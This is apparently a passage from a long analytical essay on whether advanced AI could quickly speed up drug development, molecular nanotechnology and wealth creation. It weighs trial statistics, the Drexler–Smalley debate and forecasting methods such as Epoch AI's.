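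The dates suggest that better AI led to the mathematical results more than the other way around. By METR's measure, progress at Anthropic sped up from October 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss started falling faster in February 2026. The run of major mathematical results began in May, and OpenAI's breakthroughs came only after its pretraining loss had fallen far enough. Pretraining isn't specific to mathematics, so this points to a general improvement in AI that then extended to mathematics.

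The dates don't rule out feedback, because companies were training models on mathematical problems long before the famous proofs, and that training may also have helped with AI research. A company could measure this effect by training two copies of a model, one on mathematical problems and one on the same amount of other practice, and comparing how much each improves the company's training methods.

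## Curing disease

A molecule that passes every test a computer can run still has to be tested in animals and then in people, and most molecules fail along the way. In mathematics, a theorem needs no further testing once the proof checker Lean accepts its proof.

### From a target to an approved drug

Developing a drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body whose activity seems to drive the disease. Chemists design a compound that acts on the target, and biologists test it in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials then look for a safe dose in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials test whether the drug seems to work in a few hundred patients, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in larger groups. Finally, a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, reviews the evidence.

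*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 2000 to 2018 to estimate how long each stage of drug development takes, what it costs and how many drugs pass it.

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Spending per drug | Drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31.2 | $11.8 million | 68.0% |
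| Phase 1 | 16.6 | $7.1 million | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | 27.2 | $21.0 million | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | 25.9 | $89.3 million | 65.5% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | $2.6 million | 88.3% |

The stages take almost ten years in total. About 12.5% of the drugs that enter phase 1 win approval, based on multiplying the last four success rates. An approved drug costs about $173 million to develop, including studies after approval. Including the cost of failures raises this to $516 million, and also counting the cost of tying up the money for so long raises it to $879 million.

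AI has most clearly shortened the earliest work, choosing the target and designing the molecule. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company takes an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a drug candidate, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. Even if all of this work comes before the stages in the table, the saving shortens the whole path by only 12–21%.

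AI can discard compounds that look toxic before they are tested on animals, but the mice used to test the rest still have to grow up and fall ill. In clinical trials, AI can search medical records for suitable patients, which matters because a quarter of cancer trials in one analysis failed to enrol enough people for a reliable result, according to *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*. AI can also help to read the results. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the FDA qualified a tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials. AI could draft the application for approval too, though the regulator decides how long to spend on the review. It may also improve the manufacturing process, but somebody still has to build the plant and show that every batch is the same.

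Phase 2 eliminates the largest share of drugs because it is usually the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. Based on the figures in the table, the results come about 75 months after animal testing begins, no matter how much the AI that chose the target has improved in the meantime.

### Proteins, cells and patients

AI succeeded much sooner at one problem in biology, predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which determines what it can bind to. Finding the shape of a single protein in a laboratory could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes to within about the size of an atom, and its public database now covers more than 200 million proteins.

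In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, explains that predicting protein shapes suited AI because it had a vast number of possible shapes to search, a measurable goal and many known structures. Biologists had spent decades collecting these structures in a standard format in the Protein Data Bank. They also ran a regular contest, CASP, in which teams predicted shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, so nobody could train on the answers. The first AlphaFold won in 2018 but was not accurate enough to be useful. Its developers saw from the contest how far they still had to go, and they redesigned it.

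Predicted protein shapes could therefore be checked against known structures, which people had spent about fifty years compiling. Transformer points out that no comparable "Cancer Data Bank" exists. Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so a biopsy shows a tumour at one moment and cannot show how the same cells would have changed. Cells in a dish can be watched for longer, but they lack the organs and blood supply around a real tumour. Old laboratory notebooks often leave out conditions that turned out to matter. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, says in City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) that there are good computer models of atoms, electrons and proteins, but not of patients.

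Money can fix part of this shortage. Several biotechnology companies now run experiments in bulk to produce training data, and a large enough collection, with an agreed way to score predictions, might do for cells what the Protein Data Bank did for proteins. But Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told the publication Transformer that measuring primate lifespans at scale isn't practical.

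A few companies already simulate patients. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes BioinvestGPT, which correctly predicted the results of five out of six prominent trials before they came out. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 11% of the time, and a well-informed analyst presumably more often, so the record is encouraging but far too short to justify replacing trials with predictions.

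### AI-designed drugs in trials

The AI-designed drug with the best-documented testing is rentosertib, Insilico's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI picked the target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. Going from target to a candidate ready for further testing took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

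Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report the phase 2a trial, in which 71 patients at 22 Chinese sites took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial was double-blind and mainly tested safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo, and the most common reasons for stopping treatment were liver problems or diarrhoea.

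The encouraging result was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6), a difference of about 119 ml. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range of about −10 to 250 ml for the difference. That range only just includes zero, but it means chance could explain the result. The measurement is also noisy, and two patients' readings changed by more than 600 ml between screening and the start of the trial.

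A larger trial should settle the matter. City News Service reports that phase 3 dosing began in September 2026, with 320 patients at 47 sites taking the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Insilico expects the trial to run until the end of 2029, so each patient's treatment takes up less than a third of that time. Much of the rest goes into enrolling patients and waiting for the last of them to finish. The earlier trial similarly took about 14 months to give each patient 12 weeks of treatment. Both trials run well beyond the minimum length set by biology.

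Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is closer to reaching patients. Takeda (2026) reports two phase 3 trials in which 71.4% and 69.2% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. The figures were 10.7% and 12.6% on placebo, and 32.1% and 29.7% on apremilast, an existing pill. In another trial, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate on the rival drug Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The FDA has given the application priority review, and Takeda expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027.

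Whether this counts as an AI drug is disputed. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The tracker lists no drug discovered or designed by AI that had full FDA approval as of October 2026. One failure was a drug candidate for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Verge Genomics used AI to find the candidate, but it never got past an early trial, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

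Across companies, AI-discovered drugs have done well in phase 1 trials and about as well as other drugs in phase 2. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that in a much-quoted analysis, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2. With only ten drugs, the true phase 2 success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a newer and more favourable comparison, also based on limited data, with phase 2 success rates of 45% for companies built around AI and 29% for the whole industry.

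If the pattern is real, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a natural explanation. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule behaves well in the body, and AI is good at designing molecules. Phase 2 tests whether the target was the right one. But according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues object to crediting AI even for success in phase 1, because most AI companies have worked on familiar targets with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

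### Diagnosis

AI's results in diagnosis look much more impressive. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays several doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. It starts with a short description of the patient and has to ask for everything else. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system was right on 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency cases it scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. At estimated prices, its tests cost between a third and half as much as the physicians' tests.

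The gap on the difficult cases somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because such patients would normally see specialists, and none took part. The doctors could consult reference materials but worked alone. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that GPT-5 with only a short prompt got 78.9% of these cases right, so most of the ability came from a general model rather than from Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors. This is some evidence that general progress in AI carries over to medicine, although models may have seen some of the journal's published cases in training.

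Diagnosis in this form is close to a checkable task. Every case already had a final diagnosis on file, so a grader could check the system's answer within minutes, and finding the answer required no new experiment. Some of the diagnoses on file were wrong, though. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases corrected 13 of them, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026). The simulation could also make up test results that were missing from a record.

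A cure has no such recorded answer. A system that recognised every case of Alzheimer's disease would still leave doctors with the same treatments. Better diagnosis could help indirectly by finding the right patients for trials, and directly where a treatment exists and doctors miss the disease. Microsoft did not measure whether patients fared better. It plans a study at a Boston hospital in which real patients will talk to the system.

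### Whether trials could take a year

Amodei expects trials of much better drugs to take only about a year. Teslo objects that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but doctors still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results.

Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and a drug's effect in these rats predicts its effect in patients so well that 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. That success rate hasn't been enough to attract many companies, and only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare even among patients at risk, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

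Amodei's side has a good reply, which is that a drug with a larger effect needs a smaller trial. A standard approximation for the number of patients in each of two groups is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients in each group who have the outcome, such as a fracture, and p is the average of the two. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. As an invented example, suppose 4% of untreated patients break a bone within three years. A drug that lowers this to 3% needs about 10,800 patients in all. One that lowers it to 1% needs about 870. If the company recruited 10,800 patients anyway, and the better drug worked from the first day, the difference could show up after about three months instead of three years. A larger effect can therefore buy speed as well as savings, so the chance of success and the speed are less separate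 than Teslo suggests.

Testing for side effects is harder to speed up. In the trial of 870 patients, about 435 would take the drug. If it seriously harmed one person in a thousand, the chance of seeing even one case would be only about 35%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 treated patients, however well the drug works. A trial would also have to last at least five years to detect a harm that takes five years to appear.

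By the same formula, about 11 patients per group would have been enough to detect zasocitinib's advantage over placebo, and about 26 per group its advantage over apremilast. But Takeda's application covers nearly 3,000 patients, some of whom it followed for a year or more. Those patients provide evidence about safety and whether the benefit lasts. A regulator could accept less of this evidence before approval and collect more afterwards, but it would still have to decide how much risk to accept, even for a better-designed molecule.

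### Substitutes for waiting

Another way to save years is to measure a surrogate endpoint, something that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about. The FDA accepts surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, compared with roughly half for solid tumours. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found 112% more private research investment in blood cancers and attributed the difference to how soon a drug could reach the market.

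A surrogate is useful only if it predicts the real outcome. In September 2026 Novartis announced that pelacarsen, which lowers a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood, had not reduced heart attacks and strokes in a late-stage trial. BioinvestGPT also predicted this trial wrongly, the only one of the six it missed, so neither the blood test nor the simulation could replace waiting for the outcome. A surrogate result can also arrive before the more important outcome is known. *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the lung cancer drug ivonescimab, combined with chemotherapy, delayed tumour growth longer than a leading treatment did. It is still uncertain whether patients live longer.

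AI might find better surrogates by searching for early signs that correlate with later recovery. Transformer notes that researchers would first have to validate each surrogate in trials that run at today's pace. The delay would therefore fall mainly on the first drugs of each kind.

The rules for trials can also change. Doctors testing drugs for ALS combine phases 2 and 3 and test several drugs at the same set of hospitals. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* puts the length of such a trial at 37 months, compared with a typical 6.7 years for the two phases in sequence. People designed these trials without waiting for better AI. US regulators announced further measures to speed up trials in autumn 2026. Amodei wants regulators to fast-track drugs that look very effective, while Teslo would rather make small early trials quicker and more common, because researchers learn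 the most from them about how a drug works in people.

A one-year trial is therefore plausible for a disease like psoriasis, where 16 weeks are enough to see a benefit, provided recruitment and safety rules also change. Trials that short are hard to believe for ageing or for preventing Alzheimer's disease, unless someone first validates a surrogate endpoint.

### How much a better success rate would save

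The value of better guesses depends on how long the next candidate has to wait. Let L be the time from phase 1 to approval, p the share of drugs that succeed, and g the gap between the start of one candidate's trials and the next. On average 1/p − 1 candidates fail before one succeeds, so the expected time from the first trial to the first approval is

T = L + (1/p − 1) × g.

The figures from Sertkaya and colleagues give L = 86 months and p = 12.5%, which means an average of seven failures before a success. In the first case below, a new candidate enters trials every 12 months, whatever happens to the others. In the second, researchers must learn from each failure before choosing the next candidate. By the same figures, a drug that fails does so after about 34 months. The table keeps trial length fixed and assumes that each candidate has the same independent chance of success.

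| Chance of success | New candidate every year | Next candidate waits for the last to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 14.2 years | 27.0 years |
| 25% | 10.2 years | 15.7 years |
| 50% | 8.2 years | 10.0 years |
| 100% | 7.2 years | 7.2 years |

When each attempt depends on the last, better judgment saves a lot of time. Doubling the success rate saves more than 11 years, almost as much as making every trial twice as fast. But the gains shrink quickly as the success rate rises. Going from 50% to 100% saves less than three years, and no improvement in the drugs can bring the total below 7.2 years.

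An AI company that could supply dozens of drug candidates at once would reduce g almost to zero and reach the 7.2-year minimum even with mediocre guesses, as long as it could pay for the trials and the candidates were not all based on the same mistaken idea about the disease. For a disease like Alzheimer's, that last condition may be the difficult one. Approval also means only that a drug works well enough to sell, and a cure might take several approved drugs in succession, each building on what was learned from the last.

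Some evidence suggests that p can rise substantially. According to *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials*, Pfizer raised its phase 2 success rate from 19% to 53% by using biological measurements to check early whether its drugs were working as intended. If the average drug had a 53% chance of passing phase 2, with the other stages unchanged, about 18.5% of drugs entering trials would win approval. In the second case in the table, the expected wait would fall from 27 years to a little under 20.

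### Cancer

Osteoporosis drugs have a high success rate, but their trials are slow. With cancer, researchers can often see within months whether a tumour is shrinking, but only about 6% of drugs that enter phase 1 win approval. Better predictions would therefore help more with cancer than with most diseases.

Transformer doubts that cures will come quickly. "Cancer" covers more than 200 diseases, and a tumour sends signals to distant organs before its cells reach them, so a perfect model of every protein would not explain how the disease spreads. Robots might run more experiments, but they still struggle with tasks like handling mouse pups. The Moderna cancer vaccine that some people in Silicon Valley have credited to AI entered trials in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Its developers did use machine learning.

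Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, puts more of the blame on incentives. In *F Cancer*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus relays her example of tanespimycin, a cancer drug that was hard to make and whose patent would soon expire. Further trials no longer made financial sense, however much the drug might have helped patients. New antibiotics have a similar problem. Doctors use them sparingly to slow the spread of resistance, so sales stay low however well the drugs are designed.

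AI could weaken this argument by making drugs cheaper to develop. A company that spends a third as much can profit from a smaller market, and a faster trial leaves more years on the patent. Marcus agrees with Javorsky about incentives but thinks she underrates the algorithms. He notes that many drugs probably fail because they help only some patients, and nobody understands biology well enough to tell which. An AI that could identify those patients might make abandoned drugs usable, and some of these could reach patients sooner than a new molecule because earlier trials have tested their safety.

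Better selection would also reduce the number of volunteers needed. Based on averages from Sertkaya and colleagues, about 4,000 people take part in trials for each approved cancer drug, including trials of drugs that fail. If AI doubled the success rate in phase 2, that number would fall to about 2,800. Even without that improvement, one new drug for each of 200 cancers would need about 800,000 people. Nearly ten million people die of cancer every year, so there are enough patients with the common kinds, though perhaps not with the rarest.

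## Molecular nanotechnology

Researchers who want to build objects molecule by molecule don't need to find patients or wait for a disease to progress, and few regulations slow their experiments. Once the equipment is ready, an experiment on a handful of atoms can take seconds. But nobody has built the machine that nanotechnologists have in mind, and they have not agreed on the steps that would lead to it, whereas a drug company knows which trials come next and how often drugs pass them.

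Living cells show that molecular machines can build other molecular machines. Ribosomes link amino acids into proteins according to genetic instructions, and whole cells copy themselves. Cells are only a partial example of molecular nanotechnology, though, because they build with soft materials and mostly in water.

### Drexler's nanofactory

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas, and the chemist chooses conditions that make the right reaction happen often enough. Drexler proposed positional assembly, in which a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot on the object being built. Molecules would meet only where the machine brought them together, so most unwanted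 reactions would never start.

In letters that a chemistry magazine printed as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler describes a factory that might fit on a desk, rather than the swarm of tiny robots that people often imagine. Conveyors carry molecules to the factory's smallest devices, which join them into parts. Larger devices join those parts into bigger ones until the product is large enough to see. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that tried to develop such a machine, lists the machine's inputs as electricity, a means of cooling, and simple fuels such as natural gas or propane.

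GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) lists the performance claims in *Nanosystems*. Each device would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom, and perform more than a million operations a second. A factory would make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) and could double its productive equipment in the same time.

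The last claim matters most. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A single device that placed two million atoms a second would need about 800 billion years to assemble that much. Finishing within 10,000 seconds would take about 2.5 million billion devices, too many to make one at a time. But if one device existed and the devices copied themselves, doubling their number every 10,000 seconds, there would be enough in six days. Nobody knows whether early devices could copy themselves at anything like that rate, or at all.

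### What laboratories have done

Researchers have followed two routes, which GiveWell calls "hard" and "soft". On the hard route, they move atoms with a scanning probe microscope, whose tip is as fine as a single atom. In 1990, IBM researchers spelled the company's initials in xenon atoms. Such structures usually hold together only at very low temperatures. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a review that the US Congress requested, describes sturdier results. One group used a probe to carry out every step of a simple chemical reaction, and another put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal.

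Researchers on the soft route design molecules that assemble themselves. DNA strands can fold into cubes, spheres and flasks, and one team used a DNA device to target tumours in mice. Biochemists have also designed enzymes for reactions that no natural enzyme performs. A British team built a molecular arm, driven by changes in acidity, that picks up a small molecule, moves it and puts it down.

This work is still far from producing a factory. In 2023, the physicist Philip Moriarty said that nobody had yet used scanning probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. He was speaking to titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, for *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), the most detailed account of attempts to follow Drexler's plan.

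The Nanofactory Collaboration began in the early 2000s and chose diamond because it is strong and stiff. Its researchers simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool, with the pair chemically bonded to its tip, presses the pair down until new bonds form, then pulls away. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing the brick to the wall and ripping your hand away. The researchers calculated that pulling the carbon back off the surface with the tool took less energy than leaving it there. A germanium tip failed to leave the pair behind in four simulations out of five, and a silicon tip failed every time. In a later simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. Two of these tools would also fuse if their tips touched.

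The laboratory work never got as far as testing this. Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham, the only experimental group in the project, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images. Whenever the microscope's tip lost its shape, the team had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. They then turned to silicon, where they flipped a tiny switch by mechanical force. The Collaboration had planned to have mass assembly working by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. titotal calls the research "fairly dead", though a commenter in the LessWrong thread *diamondoid bacteria nanobots* knew of at least two private companies still pursuing it.

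### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering a family of hollow carbon molecules, thought that Drexler's machines were impossible. In 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", in a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. He argued that a machine would have to hold every nearby atom to control a reaction. Because its fingers would also be made of atoms, he thought they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

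Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded together, so a machine needs to position only the molecule, as enzymes and ribosomes do. Smalley then asked what such a machine could build, arguing that enzymes work in water and that nothing that works in water can make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without water, and his machines would add precise positioning to such reactions.

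Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together causes a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He thought the reactions that work reliably would make up "a very, very short list".

Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger than Smalley's, and Smalley overstated his point about water. The National Research Council describes enzymes that work at temperatures and pressures far outside those of ordinary life, and thinks people could adapt biological machinery further. The short list of reactions is a more serious objection because only experiments can show how long the list is. It may not need to be long, since a ribosome makes every protein in the body by repeating essentially one reaction with about twenty building blocks. But a nanofactory that copies itself needs reactions that can make each of its own parts, including the tools that carry out those reactions.

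The Council did not find a specific error in Drexler's calculations, but it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such machines. A computer model may show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The experts GiveWell interviewed in 2015 generally thought some form of the technology was possible in principle. Drexler and one colleague thought a version powerful enough to change society might take only a decade with enough money and an agreed plan, while the other three expected it to take longer.

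### Yudkowsky's argument for speed

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that a superintelligence might develop nanotechnology extremely quickly. In his scenario, which resembles the one Kevin Kelly dismissed as thinkism, an AI would design proteins, order them from laboratories and let them form a crude machine. That machine would build a better one from stronger materials, and after a few generations the machines would no longer contain any protein. Yudkowsky imagined this taking about a week once the AI could predict how proteins fold. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a person would have about 19,000 years of thinking time in that week, so it could prepare thoroughly for each experiment.

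Yudkowsky meant this as an illustration and expected a real superintelligence to find a better route. He has also pointed out that critics used to doubt that any AI could predict how proteins fold, but raised this objection less often after AlphaFold 2.

AlphaFold's success supports his view only in part. AlphaFold learned from a large collection of measured protein structures, and nobody has a comparable collection for artificial molecular machines. Predicting a protein's shape is also easier than predicting how a machine with many moving parts will behave.

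The step from protein to stronger materials looks like the weakest part of the argument. In 2013 a physics doctoral student opened a LessWrong discussion, *How probable is molecular nanotech*, by asking how a soft protein could hold an unfinished piece of diamond. The diamond's unfilled bonds would tend to react with the protein. titotal adds that a biological machine would not stop two diamond tools from sticking together. Richard Jones, a physicist whom GiveWell interviewed, also doubted that soft machines could lead to hard ones. A superintelligence might get round this with a series of materials, each a little stiffer than the last, but nobody has shown that such a series exists.

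Supporters of the argument have also been wrong about dates. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. His error is a reason to distrust his sense of how hard the engineering is, but the forecast was about a world without superintelligence.

### How far simulation can go

Yudkowsky's AI needs few experiments because it can work out most of the answers in advance. The laws that govern atoms are known well enough for this. The trouble is the cost of using them. An exact description of N electrons, on a grid with K points in each direction, takes about

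K^(3N)

numbers. One unit of table salt has 28 electrons. With ten points in each direction, its description takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. The computing time for a common one grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, and for a more accurate one with the fourth power. Suppose a calculation for 100 electrons takes one minute with the first and 100 minutes with the second.

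| Electrons | Common approximation | More accurate approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

A computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only ten times as many electrons with the first method, and fewer than six times as many with the second. An AI trained on such calculations can approximate their results with far less computation, but it is generally no more accurate than the calculations themselves. Large quantum computers might do better on some of these problems.

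Researchers know which approximations to trust only because they have compared them with experiments, so the student who opened the 2013 discussion thought an AI would need a laboratory. A commenter replied that a few very slow, nearly exact calculations could replace the experiments. Chemists do check faster, approximate methods this way on small molecules, but a method that works on a small molecule may fail on a large molecular machine.

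Drexler's own answer, which another commenter took from his 2013 book *Radical Abundance*, is more persuasive. He argues that an engineer only has to find some useful structures whose behavior is easy to predict, and leave a margin for the model's errors, rather than predict how every possible structure behaves.

The value of a margin is easy to calculate. Suppose heat is the only cause of mistakes, and that a wrong reaction needs E electronvolts more energy than the right one. (Breaking a double bond between two carbon atoms takes more than six electronvolts.) The chance of a mistake is then roughly

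e^(−E/0.0257)

at room temperature. If E is 0.5, the machine makes one mistake in about 280 million operations. If the simulation was slightly wrong and E is really 0.4, mistakes are about 50 times as common. But if the designer finds a reaction with a calculated E of 1, the same simulation error still leaves less than one mistake in a million billion operations. Even then, a kilogram of product would contain about 16 billion mistakes, so the design would also have to tolerate faults, as Drexler intended.

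Margins reduce the problem but don't solve it. They help only if enough reactions have large margins, so Smalley's short list is still relevant. They also can't protect a design against something its designer left out of the simulation, such as a stray hydrogen atom that sticks to the tool.

### Noisy data and rounds of testing

An AI might try to learn about such surprises from published experiments, but laboratories use different equipment and samples, which makes their results hard to combine. A more intelligent reader can think of more explanations for a puzzling result and rule out the ones that conflict with other papers. But if several explanations fit all existing measurements, only a new measurement can decide between them. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, another LessWrong post, argues that most of the missing facts are specific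 to nanomachines, so an AI could not collect them through unrelated experiments.

How long the project takes then depends on how many rounds of building and testing must happen one after another and how long each round takes.

| Rounds in sequence | One month each | One day each | One hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 years | 3 months | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 83 years | 2.7 years | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 830 years | 27 years | 1.1 years |

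Nanotechnology has an advantage over medicine here, because the reactions take almost no time. Most of the time in each round goes into preparing samples, repairing tips and working out what went wrong, and better equipment could shorten all of these. But someone must first build that equipment without the help of nanotechnology.

titotal and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about this in the comments on titotal's essay. titotal had guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Kokotajlo objected that the important question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. People have no idea whether the project needs ten times as much work as they have done so far or a million times as much, he argued, and a million superintelligences could do enough to cover many of those possibilities. He put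 their chance of success at about 50%. titotal thought they would probably fail, because human technicians work at human speed and a fully automated laboratory would itself take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo thought it might take less than a year if a whole country helped.

However, Kokotajlo and titotal were both at least 95% confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than a bacterium is possible, and both doubted that it would be made of diamond. Kokotajlo admitted that his 50% was a guess and thought titotal's figures were guesses too. titotal's essay is good evidence about the difficulty of working with diamond but much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because his forecast assumed no intelligence explosion. The essay also described AI as useful mainly for writing code and grant applications. AI can now do far more of the theoretical work, as GPT-6 Astra's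 results on physics calculations show, so laboratory work will account for more of the remaining delay.

### Epoch AI's three steps

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes a way to replace such guesses with estimates. Forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, it argues, but hardly anyone has worked out how difficult particular technologies are. Cotra, for instance, has forecast molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of AI taking over research. Epoch AI suggests three steps:

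1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. Fix assumptions about the AI workforce, such as its size, speed, skill, computing needs and access to physical equipment.
3. Estimate how long that workforce would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would use.

Researchers would then change the assumptions to see which ones matter.

Part of this already exists as exploratory engineering, which means working out in detail how people could build something they can't build yet. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg did this for self-copying probes that would spread to other galaxies. But such studies rarely cover AI workers. The only public exception Epoch AI could think of was Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build and that would double in size within weeks.

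Exploratory engineering has sometimes worked very well. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. His equation gives the speed a rocket gains as

v = u × ln(m₀/m₁),

where u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass at launch and m₁ its mass once the fuel has gone. Staying in a low orbit takes about 7.8 kilometres a second. If air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb are left out, a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen, with an exhaust speed of about 4.5, must weigh 5.7 times as much at launch as when it is empty. With an exhaust speed of 1, it would have to weigh about 2,400 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell that liquid fuels would work and that gunpowder would not. Arthur C. Clarke likewise proposed, about 19 years early, that three satellites fixed above the equator could relay signals to almost the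 whole world.

Epoch AI admits that it picked successes and that the failures might look much worse. Drexler had already likened his work on nanotechnology to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik, and the National Research Council had likened it to Tsiolkovsky's. But Tsiolkovsky's conclusion depended on one equation and a few quantities that people could already measure. A nanofactory depends on many reactions that nobody has carried out, and a single failed reaction could rule out a whole design.

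To apply the three steps to nanotechnology, researchers would first define the goal narrowly enough to test. It might be a desktop machine that builds a working copy of itself within a month from simple molecules and electricity. They might assume a workforce of a million AIs sharing 1,000 automated microscopes, with each AI running on one chip, as good as the best human chemists and ten times as fast. They would then divide the work into stages, such as seeing the surface reliably, placing one molecule, building a small solid object, building a tool, and running many tools at once. For each stage, they would estimate how many rounds must happen in sequence, how long each round takes and how much computing power the simulations need.

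The later stages would have very wide ranges because nobody has attempted them, but the estimate could still be useful. If AIs only as good as human experts could finish within a few years, smarter ones could too, and forecasters would not need to know how a superintelligence thinks. If expert-level AIs could not, a superintelligence might still succeed, but people who expect it to would have to say which stage it would shorten and how.

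Researchers could start measuring the first stage now. Moriarty has suggested using machine learning to repair microscope tips and position atoms, the kind of work his team failed to do on diamond. A laboratory could give an AI control of a microscope, record how many hours it needs to get a clear image of a diamond surface, and repeat the test with each new model. If the time fell from months to hours, one of the few known obstacles would be gone. If it hardly changed, that would be evidence against the hope that better thinking can make up for slow equipment.

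## Creating wealth

Research on molecular machines depends on equipment that nobody has built. Trying to make money requires much less, and in 2026 several groups tested AI agents by giving them real bank accounts. But "creating wealth" can mean at least three things, and AI could achieve one without the others.

| Goal | Test of success | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent earns money | It takes in more than it spends, including the cost of running the model | Customers and rivals |
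| One AI company grows | Revenue and, eventually, profit | Capital, chips and rivals |
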